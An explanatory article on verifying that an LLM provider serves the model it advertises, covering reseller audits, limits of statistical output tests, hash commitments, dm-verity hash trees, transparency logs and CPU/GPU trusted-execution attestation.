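# Verifying an LLM's outputs with pre-committed weights and trusted execution environments

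## Why an LLM's answer is hard to check, and what the scheme consists of

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text. Most people who use one send requests over the internet to a provider, a company that runs the model on its own machines. Each request names a model, and the provider sends back text. Bruckner (2026) points out in *One Token Is Enough* that the name is only a string. Nothing in the exchange proves that the named model wrote the reply. A researcher who publishes results under a model's name has to trust the provider, and so does anyone who has agreed to be bound by a particular model's verdict.

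One proposed remedy combines two tools: a short value, published in advance, that fixes exactly which model the provider has promised, and hardware that can prove which software it is running.

### How an LLM produces an answer

Models differ mostly in their weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model responds. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. Software first splits the user's text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Inference, the running of a trained model, then has two phases. In prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time. To generate each token, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling procedure draws one using those scores. The model then generates the next token from the text with that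 token added.

A setting called temperature controls how often the random draw departs from the highest-scoring token, and a number called the sampling seed fixes the random choices, so the same scores and seed give the same token. Prefill and decode perform the same mathematical operations, but *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that prefill often processes three to five times as many tokens per second. Anyone who has the weights, the prompt and the finished answer can therefore check the answer faster than the provider generated it, by running the prompt and answer through the model together.

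### What a provider can change unseen

The user sees none of this. A provider could answer with a smaller model of the same family. It could use the right model but store the weights in a less precise number format, which is called quantization. At four bits per weight, 140 GB of weights shrink to 35 GB and fit on fewer chips. The provider could drop the older part of a long conversation so the model has less to process, or return a cached reply to a similar question. It could also put a hidden instruction before the user's prompt. The longer input costs the provider more to process, but a customer who pays by the token may be charged for it.

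A provider can profit by serving a smaller model than the one it sells. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a provider that sells Llama-3.1-405B, a very large model from Meta, but serves the 70-billion-weight version at the same price. It also mentions a more innocent case, in which a provider under heavy load reroutes requests to whatever variant has room.

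Some deviations are unintended, so an honest provider also has reason to want a check. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks. It kept the most likely tokens from being selected, and Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English prompts. They also cite tests of companies serving Kimi K2, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download), in which some vendors reached only 61–72% similarity to a reference on coarse statistics of how the model calls external tools.

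### What audits have found

Much of the later work starts from Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*. In the summer of 2024 they tested 31 commercial endpoints, an endpoint being an address at which one provider offers one model. Nine companies ran them, and all served one of four Llama models whose weights Meta had published, so the three researchers could run the same models themselves and compare. They sent each endpoint 20 to 25 prompts, collected about ten completions per prompt, and computed the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two collections of samples:

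MMD = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are completions from the reference model, y and y′ are completions from the endpoint for the same prompt, E is the average, and k counts the positions at which two completions have the same character. If the endpoint runs the reference model, completions from different sources match at about as many positions, on average, as completions from the same source, so the value is close to zero.

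Eleven of the 31 endpoints produced text that was statistically incompatible with Meta's weights. Some were far off, and Perplexity's Llama-3 8B was about as far from the reference as GPT-3.5-Turbo, a different company's model. Only two providers, Fireworks AI (caching) and Together AI (quantization), had disclosed the kind of change that alters output. The paper declares that Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. The providers and models are from 2024, so the count is out of date.

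The audits of 2026 look mostly at resellers, which forward requests to other companies' models, often at a discount or in countries where the official service is unavailable. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 such services used across 187 academic papers and examined three of them closely. They tested 24 endpoints with LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that sends fixed questions and matches the answers to a library of known models. Eleven matched a model other than the one advertised. At two services, the model sold as GPT-5 resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. On medical examination questions, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through Google's own service and about 37% through all three resellers.

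The fingerprints call for more caution. In a trial with known models behind the endpoints, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. Four of the eleven mismatches point to a larger or newer sibling of the advertised model, which is an odd substitution for a reseller trying to save money. The team says a match "supports but does not prove" identity.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 resellers of two much newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, in *What the Middleman Delivers*. For each model, they chose 25 questions that the official version answers correctly and at least two of three cheaper models miss. They asked each question five times and compared the scores. Seven of the ten resellers that undercut the official price differed from the official model, as did two of the ten that charged the same or more. A gap that large would arise by chance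 about seven times in a hundred, so price is at best a weak guide to whether a reseller's model matches the official one. When they repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later, the result changed for seven of 35 pairings of reseller and model, either from matching the official model to differing from it or the reverse.

The most concrete finding concerns hidden prompts. For the same request, the official service counted 36 input tokens, while three resellers reported 4,416 to 4,418, of which 4,224 came from a cache. Either a long instruction placed before every request or false token counts would produce this pattern, and Wu and colleagues cannot tell which it was. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a proposal for auditing providers, points out that misreported token counts leave no trace in the text.

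Other audits report widely varying proportions. *KBF* (2026), which tests the recall of obscure facts, flagged 7 of 28 reseller endpoints, mostly for expensive proprietary models. Bruckner asked 165 models for single words, such as a random number between 1 and 100, and compared how often each answer came up. Of 34 pairs of providers that claimed to serve the same model, 10 differed by more than he would expect if they did. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) used a related method and flagged 14 of 15 such pairs. It attributed the differences to quantization and to differences in the low-level routines that run on the chips. A customer might object to quantization but accept different routines. Each audit's figure depends on which endpoints the auditors picked and how small a difference they counted, so none is a rate of fraud. Together, however, the figures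 establish that the model name a provider gives is weak evidence of what it ran.

### Why tests on outputs stay statistical

All these tests work from text, and an LLM generates text partly at random, so the same model can answer a question differently each time and two models can give the same answer. A tester can only collect many answers and calculate how improbable they would be if the provider were honest. Honest providers also differ from one another. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, lists undocumented temperatures, repetition penalties and default instructions that providers set, and a test that tolerates all of these is less sensitive.

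A dishonest provider can make matters worse by cheating only some of the time. If it sends a fraction ρ of requests to a cheaper model, the tester sees the mixture

P(observed) = (1 − ρ) · P(advertised) + ρ · P(substitute)

and for small ρ this is nearly the honest distribution. Cai and colleagues mixed the output of a quantized model into that of the original and found that, at a share of 20%, the test of Gao and colleagues did no better than chance. Wu and colleagues simulated a reseller that replaced a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's answers with those of its cheaper sibling GPT-6 Luna, and their test caught it in 4% of runs. Newer methods do better. With 200 requests, *API-TAIL* detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and it wrongly flagged no honest endpoint more than 6.9% of the time. In one of the remaining settings, where the substitute was an earlier release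 from the same family, it detected nothing, and doubling the number of requests did not help. There is also a cruder evasion. A provider that recognises well-known test questions can send just those to the real model.

Better statistics may narrow these gaps, but the verdict will still apply to an endpoint over some period rather than to a single answer. Suppose a provider announces on 1 March that it will serve a particular open-weight model with 140 GB of weights. On 1 September a customer receives an answer, and later claims that a different model wrote it. A thousand new answers collected in October would provide very little evidence about the September answer, so the two sides need evidence tied to that specific answer.

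### Hashes and trusted execution environments

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same value, but changing a single weight gives an entirely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share a value. A provider can therefore publish the hash of its weights as a commitment, which binds it to those weights without revealing them. For large files, the commitment is usually a root hash, the single value at the top of a tree of hashes.

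A commitment fixes a file but cannot show that any machine used it, so the scheme relies on hardware for that. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated part of a machine, designed so that the machine's operator cannot read or alter its contents. When the TEE starts, the hardware takes a measurement, which is a hash of the software and settings being loaded. The hardware can then issue an attestation, a statement about that start-up signed with a key held in the hardware. Nvidia has built TEE support into its recent data-centre chips, so an LLM can run inside a TEE at a usable speed.

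Cai and colleagues describe the effect as shifting trust from the provider's honesty to the integrity of the hardware's manufacturer. They add the condition that outsiders must be able to inspect the software and to obtain and verify the models' hashes. An attested hash is useful only to someone who knows what it should be, and outsiders can learn this from the commitment of 1 March.

### The five steps

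Applied to the disputed answer, the scheme runs as follows.

1. Commit. On 1 March the provider computes the root hash of the 140 GB of weights and publishes it in a way that fixes the date.
2. Load. A machine with a TEE reads the weights into protected memory, and a program there recomputes the root hash.
3. Attest. The hardware signs its statement of what it started, in a form that lets outsiders connect it with the root hash.
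4. Answer or re-run. The program inside the TEE generates the customer's answer, or it processes again a prompt that an ordinary machine answered earlier.
5. Compare. A verifier, meaning anyone who checks the claim, compares the root hash from the TEE with the one published on 1 March, and the output from the TEE with the answer in dispute.

The fourth step contains a choice, and it divides the scheme into two forms that ask for quite different things.

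In one form of the scheme, the TEE generates the original answer and signs it. This requires the provider to have had the whole service running on suitable hardware by 1 September, because nobody can add the proof afterwards. The TEE also adds some overhead to every answer, even if nobody ever disputes it. For a model with 8 billion weights on a single Nvidia H100 chip, Cai and colleagues measured a throughput loss of about 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and about 15% with one. The verifier can check the signature, the attestation and the root hash on an ordinary computer, without the weights or a chip that could run them.

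In the other form, the provider serves customers from ordinary machines and uses a TEE only when someone challenges an answer. This is much cheaper if challenges are rare, but the provider must keep the weights and software for months, along with a record of each answer: the full prompt including any hidden instruction, the sampling settings, the seed and the output. The verifier must wait for the TEE to rerun the model and then judge whether the result is close enough to the original, since two runs of the same model can differ slightly even when the provider is honest.

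The provider must also commit to a record of the prompt, settings and seed when it sends the answer, as it did with the weights in March. Otherwise it could rewrite the prompt after a complaint, adding an instruction to repeat the disputed text word for word, and almost any model would comply. Even with a committed record, a matching re-run shows only that the committed model gives this answer to this input. It does not show which machine or model wrote the original, although the difference doesn't matter to most customers.

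Since the model in the example is open-weight, a customer with enough chips could also download it and repeat the run, but the provider would then have to take the customer's word for the result. A run inside a TEE gives both sides, and any arbitrator, something they can check for themselves. It also works when the weights are secret. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) note in *Complete Security and Privacy for AI Inference in Decentralized Systems* that providers are reluctant to release their weights. They wrote the paper for Nesa, a company that sells inference of this kind.

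By the time of the complaint, the provider can no longer choose between the two forms. If it was serving the model from a TEE on 1 September, the customer already has a signed answer. Otherwise, checking the answer depends on the record and the second run.

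## Committing to the weights in advance

On 1 March the provider in the example publishes a value that commits it to its 140 GB of weights. Cryptographers want such a commitment to be hiding and binding. Rotem (2023), in *Topics in Cryptography (CS 355) Lecture #3*, illustrates both properties with a locked, opaque box. Alice locks a message in the box, gives the box to Bob and hands over the key later. The box is hiding because Bob cannot tell what the message is until he has the key, and binding because Alice cannot change the message after she gives him the box.

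A hash function can provide both. To commit to a message m, Alice picks a long random number r and publishes

c = H(m, r)

where H is the hash function. She opens the commitment by revealing m and r, and Bob recomputes c. To cheat, she would need two different messages that lead to the same c. Rotem shows that if H behaved like a perfectly random function with 256-bit outputs, someone who computed it q times would find such a pair with a probability of at most (q² + 1)/2²⁵⁶. For 2⁸⁰ computations, which is more than a trillion trillion, that is about 1 in 2⁹⁶.

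The provider chooses the weights itself, so if the hash function is weak, it could find two sets with the same hash before it publishes anything. In Cryptopals' *Kelsey and Kohno's Nostradamus Attack*, an exercise in breaking hash functions much weaker than SHA-256, a forger publishes a hash before the baseball season and produces a matching list of all 2,430 scores afterwards.

The published hash of a model is usually computed without the secret number r. Silde (2025), in *Commitments and Zero-Knowledge*, explains that a plain hash H(m) is still binding, but hides the message only if the message is unpredictable. Nobody can guess 140 GB of weights they have never seen, but anyone with a copy of a model can hash it and check for a match. This could expose a company that sold an unmodified open-weight model as its own. The provider in the example benefits from the lack of hiding, because its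 model is public and customers can check the hash.

### The hash tree

A single hash over the whole file would be binding, but anyone who wanted to check a small piece of the file would have to read all of it. A hash tree avoids this. The Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* page describes the format that several of the tools below use. Software cuts the data into blocks of 4 KB (4,096 bytes) and computes a 32-byte SHA-256 hash of each. It packs these hashes into new 4 KB blocks, 128 to a block, and hashes those blocks in turn. It repeats this until all the remaining hashes fit into one block, and the hash of that block is the root hash. For 140 GB the numbers are:

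| Level | Hashes | Blocks that hold them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (hashes of the data) | 34,179,688 | 267,029 |
| 2 | 267,029 | 2,087 |
| 3 | 2,087 | 17 |
| 4 | 17 | 1 |
| Root | 1 | none |

The tree has 269,134 blocks, or about 1.1 GB, which is 0.8% of the size of the weights. The root is 32 bytes long.

To check data block 12,345,678, counting from zero, the checker hashes it and compares the result with the hash at position 78 in block 96,450 of the first level. A cheat could have altered that entry too, so the checker hashes block 96,450 and compares the result with position 66 in block 753 of the second level. The hash of block 753 should be at position 113 in block 5 of the third level, and the hash of block 5 should be at position 5 in the single block at the top. The checker then hashes the top block and compares the result with the root. The whole check requires five hashes and reading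 16 KB of the tree. Software can do this for every block as it reads the weights from disk, which is how a TEE can enforce the commitment. The checker must get the root from a trustworthy source, because the tree has nothing above the root to check it against.

The size of the data also needs to be published along with the root or hashed together with it, because two different files can have the same root. The Linux kernel documentation's page on *fs-verity*, a related tool, points out that a large file has the same root as a small file that consists of exactly the large file's top block. In the example, a 4 KB file could pass for the 140 GB of weights. This doesn't require breaking SHA-256, because the two trees end in the same block.

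If the weights are secret, the provider should keep the rest of the tree secret too. The *fs-verity* page requires encrypted files to have encrypted trees, since the tree contains hashes of the original data. Someone with a secret model's tree could hash the blocks of a public model and look for matches. If the secret model was a modified version of the public one with some layers unchanged, and the blocks lined up, the matches would reveal which layers were unchanged.

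### Packing a model so that others get the same root

A model is stored as a folder of files. Two honest people who pack the same folder in a different order, or with different versions of a tool, will get different root hashes, so the packing has to be repeatable byte for byte to be useful to outsiders.

Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells LLM inference inside TEEs, has published a tool for this called Modelwrap. It downloads one exact revision of a model from Hugging Face, the site where most open-weight models are published, and compares the files with the site's checksums. It then puts the files into a standard layout, writes them to a read-only disk image and builds the hash tree over that image. Tinfoil's *Model weights*, a guide for customers, states that the root depends only on the revision and a numbered "pack schema", which fixes the layout and the tools. By default Modelwrap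 runs inside a fixed software package, and Tinfoil's *modelwrap* (2026) warns that without that package the result depends on which versions of the tools the user has installed.

By Tinfoil's own measurements, Modelwrap takes 5 seconds for a 549 MB model, about 4 minutes for the 183 GB of GPT-OSS-120B and about 13 and a half minutes for the 554 GB of Kimi K2. At those speeds, the 140 GB in the example would take a little over three minutes. Tinfoil also measured a storage overhead of about 0.8%, which matches the arithmetic. The provider runs Modelwrap only once per model, so it is no obstacle to committing.

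Modelwrap puts a salt, an extra value, in front of every block before hashing it. It derives the salt from the model's public name and revision, so the salt hides nothing, whereas a secret random salt would do the job of r in the formula above. Identical files under a different name also get a different root. Different roots therefore do not show that the weights differ, although equal roots for data of equal size do show that the weights are the same.

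### What else the commitment has to cover

Even with the weights fixed, a provider can change the answer in many ways. The table lists the other things that determine an output.

| Part | What a provider could still do if the commitment left it out |
|---|---|
| Tokenizer, which converts text into token numbers and back | Swap "yes" and "no" when it converts the answer back into text |
| Number format used in the computation | Read the committed 16-bit weights and round them to four bits before use |
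| Chat template, which joins the messages of a conversation into one text and marks who wrote each | Drop earlier messages, pass off the user's words as the provider's instructions, or write the start of the answer for the model |
| System prompt, the standing instructions placed before the conversation | Tell the model to favour one party or recommend a product |
| Inference code, the program that runs the model | Cut long inputs short, block certain words, or load an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour |
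| Sampling rule, including the temperature | Make the answers more erratic, or exclude all but the likeliest tokens |
| Seed rule | Generate many answers with different seeds and send the one it likes best |

The adapter is perhaps the most awkward of these, because it defeats the purpose of the root hash without touching a single committed weight.

The simplest way to cover several parts at once is to list a hash for each part in a manifest and commit to the manifest. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes this approach, with one signed manifest that can cover weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets. However, a list of a model's files does not determine how a server will use them. For example, vLLM, a widely used inference program, has startup options that load a different chat template or quantize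 the weights.

Tinfoil's configuration file therefore goes further. Its sample for Gemma 4 31B, a Google model, gives the model's revision and root hash, the hash of the software package that contains the inference program, and the full start command. It does not fix a system prompt or a seed. In most services, the system prompt, seed and temperature arrive with each request, so in March a provider can at most commit to a rule for them, such as "no system prompt, temperature zero". The record of each answer should include the values actually used.

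A plain hash does not reliably hide short items. If a provider publishes a hash of its confidential system prompt, a competitor can hash a few million plausible prompts and look for a match. A temperature is even easier to guess because it has so few likely values. The provider therefore needs to hash each confidential item m with a separate secret random number r, as in H(m, r).

### Proving the date

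The customer in the example must be able to show in September that the provider published this root in March, and published the same one to everybody. A page on the provider's website is poor evidence, because the provider can edit it or show different visitors different versions.

Software developers have the same problem with program code, and many of them use a transparency log, a public list that the operator can only add to. The operator builds a hash tree over the list and regularly signs its size and root. As The Go Blog explains, users can then ask for two short proofs. An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the list, and users check it by hashing up to the root, as with a block of weights. A consistency proof shows that today's list contains yesterday's list unchanged.

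A dishonest operator could still keep two lists and show one of them only to its victim. Cox and Valsorda (2019) consider this case in *Proposal*, the design for the Go programming language's log. The operator would have to keep showing the false list to the victim, and to nobody else, for as long as the log is in use. If the victim ever compares signed roots with another user, the roots will be inconsistent, and the signatures will prove that the operator cheated. This protection depends on users comparing roots, so newer logs rely on witnesses, independent parties that check the list as it grows. *Rekor v2*, the announcement of a new version of the log run by the open-source signing project Sigstore, listed witnessing as a planned feature.

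The log proves that an entry exists and in what order the entries came, but it may not prove their dates. According to Nvidia's *Rekor v2 Signing*, entries in the new version carry no signed time of their own, so the provider needs a timestamp authority, a separate service that signs a hash together with the current time. A provider could easily overlook this and discover in September that it can't prove the date of its March entry.

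Like a timestamped log entry, a blockchain entry shows that the commitment existed by a certain date, but the chain relies on many participants instead of one operator. Ethereum Blog's *on anti pre revelation games* (2015) describes the usual procedure for games and votes, in which everyone submits a hash before a deadline, and then everyone reveals the original for the others to compare with the hash. Only the 32-byte root and a few other details have to go on the chain, so the size of the model doesn't matter.

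If only two parties are involved, they need neither, because the provider can write the root into the contract that both sign on 1 March. Public logs become useful when strangers need to check an answer or when customers arrive later.

### Why a signature on the files does less

In April 2025, Google (2025) announced the first stable version of a library for signing models, developed with Nvidia and the security company HiddenLayer. A signature lets users check that a model comes from a particular publisher and that nobody has changed it since. This helps with open-weight models because users cannot tell from a root hash alone who made the weights. If Meta signs its files, a customer can check that the provider committed to Meta's model rather than a doctored copy on the same site.

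But a publisher can validly sign any number of models, and a signature alone has no reliable date and doesn't show which model the publisher promised to use. Cox and Valsorda rejected a design based on signed certificates alone because an attacker who took over the signing server could make a certificate for a malicious version and show it to one victim, with little risk that anyone else would notice. Tinfoil adds that someone who controls the machine could alter the files after the program has checked the signature.

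Google recommends using the library with Sigstore's log, which makes signatures public. A publisher can still sign two models and send them to different users, and the log helps expose this only if someone checks it. Google therefore overstates the protection when it says the log makes it impossible to give different users different models.

### Committing to many models and revealing one

The same freedom allows an attack on commitments. Suppose a provider publishes twenty root hashes on 1 March, each for a slightly different model. When a dispute arises in September, the provider runs all twenty models on the disputed question, finds one that gives the answer it wants, and presents that model's root as the commitment. The root has a genuine March date and passes every check.

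The attack does not break the binding property. Binding means that nobody can open one commitment in two ways, and this provider opens each of its commitments in only one way. If every model had an independent chance p of giving the desired answer, the chance that at least one of k models gives it would be

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 10% and k = 20, this is 88%. The real figure would be lower because models derived from the same original tend to agree, but extra commitments take very few resources, since the provider can store one copy of the weights and a list of small changes. If the commitment covers the system prompt, the provider can vary only the prompt.

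The provider could even put all twenty models under a single root, because a hash tree lets its owner reveal one branch without the others. It could later open only the branch that suits it, and a verifier who checks that branch would never learn that the others exist. The rules must therefore say that a commitment covers exactly one model and require the provider to reveal the full manifest when it opens the commitment.

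Allowing only one registered commitment per purpose solves the problem of separate roots. Each entry names the provider, the purpose (for example, "answers to customers of service X from 1 March"), the version and the root, and only the first entry for a given purpose and version counts. Go's log is a precedent, since it records one hash for each version of each package. Cox and Valsorda wanted to prevent even a package's author from changing the code of an existing version. A provider that improves its model registers a new version, and each answer falls under the version in force when the customer received it.

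Somebody must then watch the log for extra entries. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) notes that an attacker who publishes a bad version of a Go package cannot hide or delete the log entry, so the package's maintainers can set up alerts for their own name. With model weights, the provider itself could add the extra entries, so its customers have to watch for them. Sigstore's new log no longer has a search index, so a customer who wants all of a provider's entries has to read through the log in bulk.

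Watching one name does not help if the provider registers its other nineteen models under the names of other companies. The contract or rule that binds the provider should therefore identify the entry before any dispute begins, and specify what happens if the provider refuses to open its commitment. *Commit-Reveal²* (2025) describes how, when participants generate a random number jointly, the last one to reveal can withhold its number if it dislikes the result. A provider that expects to lose a dispute has the same reason to claim that it has misplaced the weights, unless the contract or rule treats a missing model as a loss for the provider.

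### Open and secret weights

In the example, the provider commits to an open-weight model, so anyone with enough disk space can download the stated revision, run Modelwrap with the stated schema and compare roots. This needs no AI chips because it doesn't involve running the model. If the roots match, the customer knows exactly which model the provider promised, and can read other people's tests of it or run their own.

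If the weights are secret, nobody outside the provider can recompute the root. Tinfoil offers an encrypted version of Modelwrap for this case, and claims only that users can check that they are "getting the same model every time". The root would be equally valid for an excellent model, a poor one or a copy of somebody else's. The published size is a weak clue, because a provider could pad a small model to 140 GB with useless data. If a provider commits to a secret model in March and the TEE reports the same root in September, the customer learns that the weights have not changed. To learn anything else about the weights, someone has to examine the model and compute the root from the same files.

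## Proving which weights a machine has loaded and which answer it gave

The commitment of 1 March fixes which weights the provider promised to use. By September the customer needs evidence that a particular machine loaded those weights and that the disputed answer came from it. Both proofs start with an attestation, which Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write as

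σ = Sign(Hash(code), nonce)

The hardware creates this signature with a private key that it protects from all software outside the TEE. Hash(code) is the measurement of the software the machine started, and the nonce is a random number that the verifier picks for each attestation. Without the nonce, a provider could send an old attestation from when the machine was running the right software.

The verifier must also check that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip and that the measured software is what the provider promised, because a valid signature doesn't establish either. It checks the key using certificates from the chip's manufacturer, and the software by comparing the measurement with published reference values.

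### The processor's report

A server that runs LLMs has a general-purpose processor (CPU), usually from Intel or AMD, and one or more graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the arithmetic. The CPU and each GPU produce separate attestations.

On the CPU, the TEE is a confidential virtual machine. A virtual machine (VM) is a simulated computer running on a physical one. Normally the hypervisor, the program that manages VMs, can read all of a VM's memory. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV-SNP in the version that also protects against tampering) prevent this. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) explain in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that the CPU encrypts each confidential VM's memory with a temporary key unique to that VM. The provider can still switch the machine off at any time.

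The CPU takes its measurements while the VM starts. According to Tinfoil, the company behind Modelwrap, the CPU on its servers measures the firmware first, because the firmware runs first. It then measures the kernel, which is the core of the operating system, and the files the kernel needs to start. The measurement also covers the kernel's command line, a short set of settings the kernel receives at startup. The CPU puts the resulting hashes into a report and signs it.

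To check the signature, the verifier follows a chain of certificates, which are signed statements about who holds a key, up to the manufacturer's root certificate. Tinfoil's client software has AMD's root certificate built in, so nobody can substitute a false one by sending it with the report. If the chain is valid, a real AMD processor signed the report, but it could have measured any software.

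Whoever built that software supplies its reference values, and this may be the provider itself. Tinfoil keeps its configuration in a public GitHub repository, where an automated workflow builds each release, computes the expected measurements and records them in Sigstore's log. The system image is reproducible byte for byte, so a sceptic can rebuild it and compare. Without a reproducible build, a match would show only that the machine's measurement is the same as the one the provider published.

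### The graphics processor's report

Nvidia calls its TEE support for GPUs Confidential Computing. It arrived with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and continues in Blackwell, which includes the B200. Nvidia has published few of the details, so Gu and colleagues worked out much of the design by intercepting the traffic between an H100 and its software. They describe this sequence:

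1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique secret key into fuses on the chip. Only a security processor inside the GPU can read it.
2. When the GPU starts, it runs code from a memory that nobody can change. This code checks Nvidia's signature on the firmware before letting it run.
3. The GPU combines its fused secret with measurements of the firmware to derive a second key, the attestation key. The fused key signs a certificate for this second key.
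4. The verifier collects five certificates, which lead from the attestation key through the individual GPU to Nvidia's root. It replaces the root certificate with its own copy, in case someone has tampered with the driver that supplied it, and asks an Nvidia online service whether Nvidia has revoked any of the others.
5. The verifier requests the report, which the GPU signs with the attestation key. It contains 64 records, each with the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a group of settings.
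6. The verifier reads the driver and firmware versions from the report, downloads Nvidia's signed reference values for those versions and compares them with the hashes. A single mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected state.

This verifier is a program inside the confidential VM, and the GPU should do no work until it passes the program's check. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, state that programs may run on the GPU only after a successful attestation. However, according to release notes that Nvidia (2025) published in the same month, the driver waits for a "ready" bit, which the attestation software can set but a user can also set manually. Outsiders therefore need to know that the software in the VM performs the check. The notes also mention a developer mode in which the bit is set from the start. A GPU in that mode fails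 attestation, so a verifier that runs the check will detect it.

Nvidia writes both the firmware and the reference values, and most of the firmware is closed. A match shows that the GPU is running what Nvidia released, which may still have flaws. When Gu and colleagues scanned an H100's control registers from outside the VM in confidential mode, 99.78% read as zero, but 1,042 still returned values, and no public document explains what most of the registers do. They also found that some of the data used to manage commands is stored unencrypted in memory that the host can change. A hostile host could use this to reorder, repeat or drop commands to the GPU, which the team describes as a partial loss of integrity. Integrity matters more here than secrecy because the customer wants to know that the GPU ran the right computation. The team reported its findings to Nvidia.

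### Joining the two reports

Confidential mode on an Nvidia GPU works only with a confidential VM. When the two connect, the driver in the VM and the firmware in the GPU agree on secret keys, which they then use to encrypt the data they exchange. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that each message also carries an authentication tag and a running counter, so the receiver rejects a message that someone has altered or sent twice. The weights need this protection because they cross that connection after the VM reads them.

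Genuine CPU and GPU reports alone do not prove that the two chips are in the same machine, because a provider could send the CPU report of one machine with the GPU report of another. In Tinfoil's design, the VM's start-up code links them. It requests a report from every attached GPU, checks it with Nvidia's tool and aborts if the check fails. Since the CPU has measured that code, a client that verifies the CPU's report also knows that every GPU passed. The client has only one report to check, but it relies on the start-up code being correct, so somebody should have reviewed that code.

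Nvidia offers a remote service that checks a combined GPU report and set of CPU measurements against reference values. The owner of an encrypted model can wait for the result before handing over the decryption key. According to Nvidia, attestation typically happens once, at start-up, and therefore adds no delay to individual requests. However, the report may be months old when a customer's request arrives, so everything that happens after start-up depends on how the measured software behaves.

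### Does the GPU encrypt its memory?

Published accounts contradict each other on whether the GPU encrypts weights in its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in the same package as the GPU chip and holds the weights while the model runs. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the Blackwell generation introduces HBM encryption. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, likewise write that weights stay encrypted in GPU memory. But *CloakLM* (2026) reports that in both generations the GPU controls who may read the HBM but keeps the weights there as plaintext, because decrypting them at every access would slow the chip too much.

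Gu and colleagues' analysis of the H100 shows that data must be in plaintext in the GPU's memory for the GPU to process it, and that a firewall keeps the host out of the protected region.

The best evidence on the B200 is in Nvidia's release notes, which have a separate entry for each product. The entry for the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, a card with external memory chips, states that the GPU encrypts its traffic with that memory. The entries for the H100 and the B200 mention only encrypted transfers between the GPU and the VM. Nvidia is unlikely to have listed memory encryption for the smaller card and omitted it for the B200 if both had it, so *CloakLM* is very probably right that the B200 does not encrypt its memory traffic. Neither of the works that claim otherwise tested this. When *Confidential LLM Inference* appeared, no cloud company offered Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode. Asad and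 Grunseid measured speed and state that they did not audit any security property.

The difference matters little for checking answers and more to a provider that keeps its weights secret. To read or change weights in HBM, an attacker would have to open the package and probe the connections inside, which would be likely to destroy the chip. Nvidia does not claim to protect against such sophisticated physical attacks.

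### Weights arrive after the attestation

Both reports describe the machine at launch, when the weights were still on disk. They can show the customer that the machine started vLLM, the inference program, but not which 140 GB of weights vLLM then read.

Tinfoil closes this gap by having the CPU attest the root hash of the weights and the code that will check the weights against it, both of which exist at launch. The code is dm-verity, the part of the Linux kernel that works with the hash trees described above. In the example, the provider puts the root hash of 1 March on the kernel's command line, which the CPU's measurement covers. When vLLM later reads the weights, dm-verity hashes each block and follows the tree up to the root. If the result matches the root hash from the command line, vLLM receives the block. Otherwise it receives a read error and the model does not load. The inference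 program needs no changes because the kernel does all of this. Android phones have protected their system software in the same way since 2013.

If a provider replaced the data on the disk with a cheaper model, the reads would fail, even if it made the swap while the machine was running, because dm-verity checks each block as the machine reads it. The provider could also put the cheaper model's root hash on the command line. That model would load, but the measurement would no longer match the reference value. Using a kernel without dm-verity would also change the measurement.

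Tinfoil's production servers use one more hash. The command line contains the hash of the configuration file described earlier, and that file contains the root hash. The start-up code checks the file against its hash before using it, so a single measurement covers both the weights and how the server uses them.

However, dm-verity checks only the disk it is set up for. The measured software could still download an adapter from the internet, so someone has to read the software, or at least its list of permitted connections, to rule this out.

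The customer in September also needs to choose the right reference value. Tinfoil's router, which forwards customers' requests to the machines running the models, looks up the expected measurement in the latest release of the model's repository. This suits a service that updates its software often. But if a provider with this arrangement published a release with different weights in August, its machines would still pass the check in September. The customer would discover the change only by comparing that release's root hash with the one from 1 March.

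### What the check on loading costs

In Tinfoil's own tests on fast solid-state disks, reading a model took about 80% longer with dm-verity than without it when every block had to come from the disk (a cold cache). At that rate, a one-minute load would take about 1 minute 48 seconds. The server typically loads the model once, when it starts. After the weights reach GPU memory, dm-verity has nothing left to check and the model runs at full speed. Tinfoil expects Linux 6.19 to reduce the slowdown, saying it improves such reads by roughly 35%.

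A simpler way to measure the weights is to load them into protected memory and hash them there. Duddu and He do this once at start-up and reuse the result for every answer. Their hash covers the adapter as well as the base model. Hashing took between 58 and 65 seconds for three models of 7 to 9 billion weights. If those models use two bytes per weight, hashing 140 GB at the same rate would take roughly eight to ten minutes, which is slow but tolerable for a server that runs for weeks. This hash of the whole set of weights will not equal a dm-verity root, so the provider must decide in March which of the two to publish.

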